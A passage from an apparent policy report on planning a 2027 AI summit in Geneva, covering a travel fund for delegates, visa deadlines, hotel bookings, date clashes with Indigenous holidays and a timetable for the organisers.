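If flights cost twice as much and each delegate also received 500 francs for lost earnings, the higher total would be about 554,000 francs, or 9% of the cost of the event. The 30,000 francs allotted to outside speakers in the draft would pay for eight to 11 delegates.

Switzerland could afford the fund. The higher estimate in the table is slightly less than the 375,000 francs the draft sets aside for lunches and coffee breaks, and the proposed share of sponsorship would cover it. The fund would cost between 8% and 11% of the two ministries' own contribution of 3.4 million francs. One hundred delegates would still be fewer than one in 20 of the people at the core summit, so they would need places in the smaller sessions as well as flights.

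### Visas, hotels and dates

A delegate with funding still cannot attend if the visa comes too late. Applicants must apply at the Swiss embassy or consulate responsible for the place where they live, which may be in another country. The organisation inviting them must vouch for them, and appointments are generally available up to six months ahead, according to *Travel preparation* by CAGI, a welcome centre for international Geneva. It adds that the Swiss foreign ministry recommends submitting the form two months before travelling, so that the appointment takes place at least 20 days before departure.

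For someone flying on 20 June 2027, appointments should become available around 20 December 2026. They should submit the form by 20 April 2027 and attend the appointment by 31 May. Many Bletchley guests had at most a month's notice, which would be too little to follow the official advice.

The host can help by sending the earliest invitations to people who need visas and giving consulates a list of their names. It cannot guarantee visas, because officials must still assess each application. Each organisation should therefore be able to name a substitute, and a delegate who cannot travel should have the right to speak by video. The draft budget includes 50,000 francs for streaming and hybrid events, and 250,000 for translation.

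Alanoca and Okolo call Geneva one of the world's most expensive cities and ask for support for the participants who most need it. The timing may make hotels even more expensive. The Swiss papers give 21 to 25 June as the dates of AI for Good, which attracts more than 5,000 people. According to the brochure for sponsors, over 10,000 people are expected in Geneva for a week of events. A host that waited until spring to book rooms for its poorest guests would probably pay the higher price in the table, and might not find rooms. It could reserve 100 now and release any it did not need.

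Holding the events together also has advantages. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* listing, the summit will take place alongside AI for Good and PAIRS, the symposium on participatory AI. A researcher from Lagos could attend all three on one trip. AI for Good began charging for entry in 2026, but ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) lists civil society delegations among those still admitted free.

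Dates can exclude people too, as New Delhi's did by clashing with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Both fall in February in 2027, so the Geneva summit avoids them. But its dates include 21 June, which is National Indigenous Peoples Day in Canada and the Andean new year, a public holiday in Bolivia. This clash matters more because Indigenous groups were already missing from the UN Dialogue.

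Moving the summit now would disrupt everyone else's plans. Instead, the organisers could ask Indigenous organisations whether the clash matters to them and, if it does, put the sessions that concern them on 22 June. Future hosts could avoid the problem by publishing two or three possible dates and asking for objections before booking the venue.

Switzerland still has time to adopt most of these rules. A realistic timetable would be:

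| Date | Task |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Publish the current sponsorship packages; reserve hotel rooms |
| January 2027 | Publish sponsors' names, the criteria for invitations and the disclosure form; open the travel fund |
| February | Invite guests who need visas and confirm who will pay for them |
| 20 April | Recommended deadline for visa forms |
| May | Publish participants' disclosures and any exceptions to the limit on seats |
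| 31 May | Last recommended date for visa appointments |
| September | Publish the summit's accounts, including what each sponsor paid and received |

If the organisers fall behind, they should delay the disclosure forms rather than the invitations. Participants can still name their funders in June, but someone who first hears about the summit in May may not get a visa in time.
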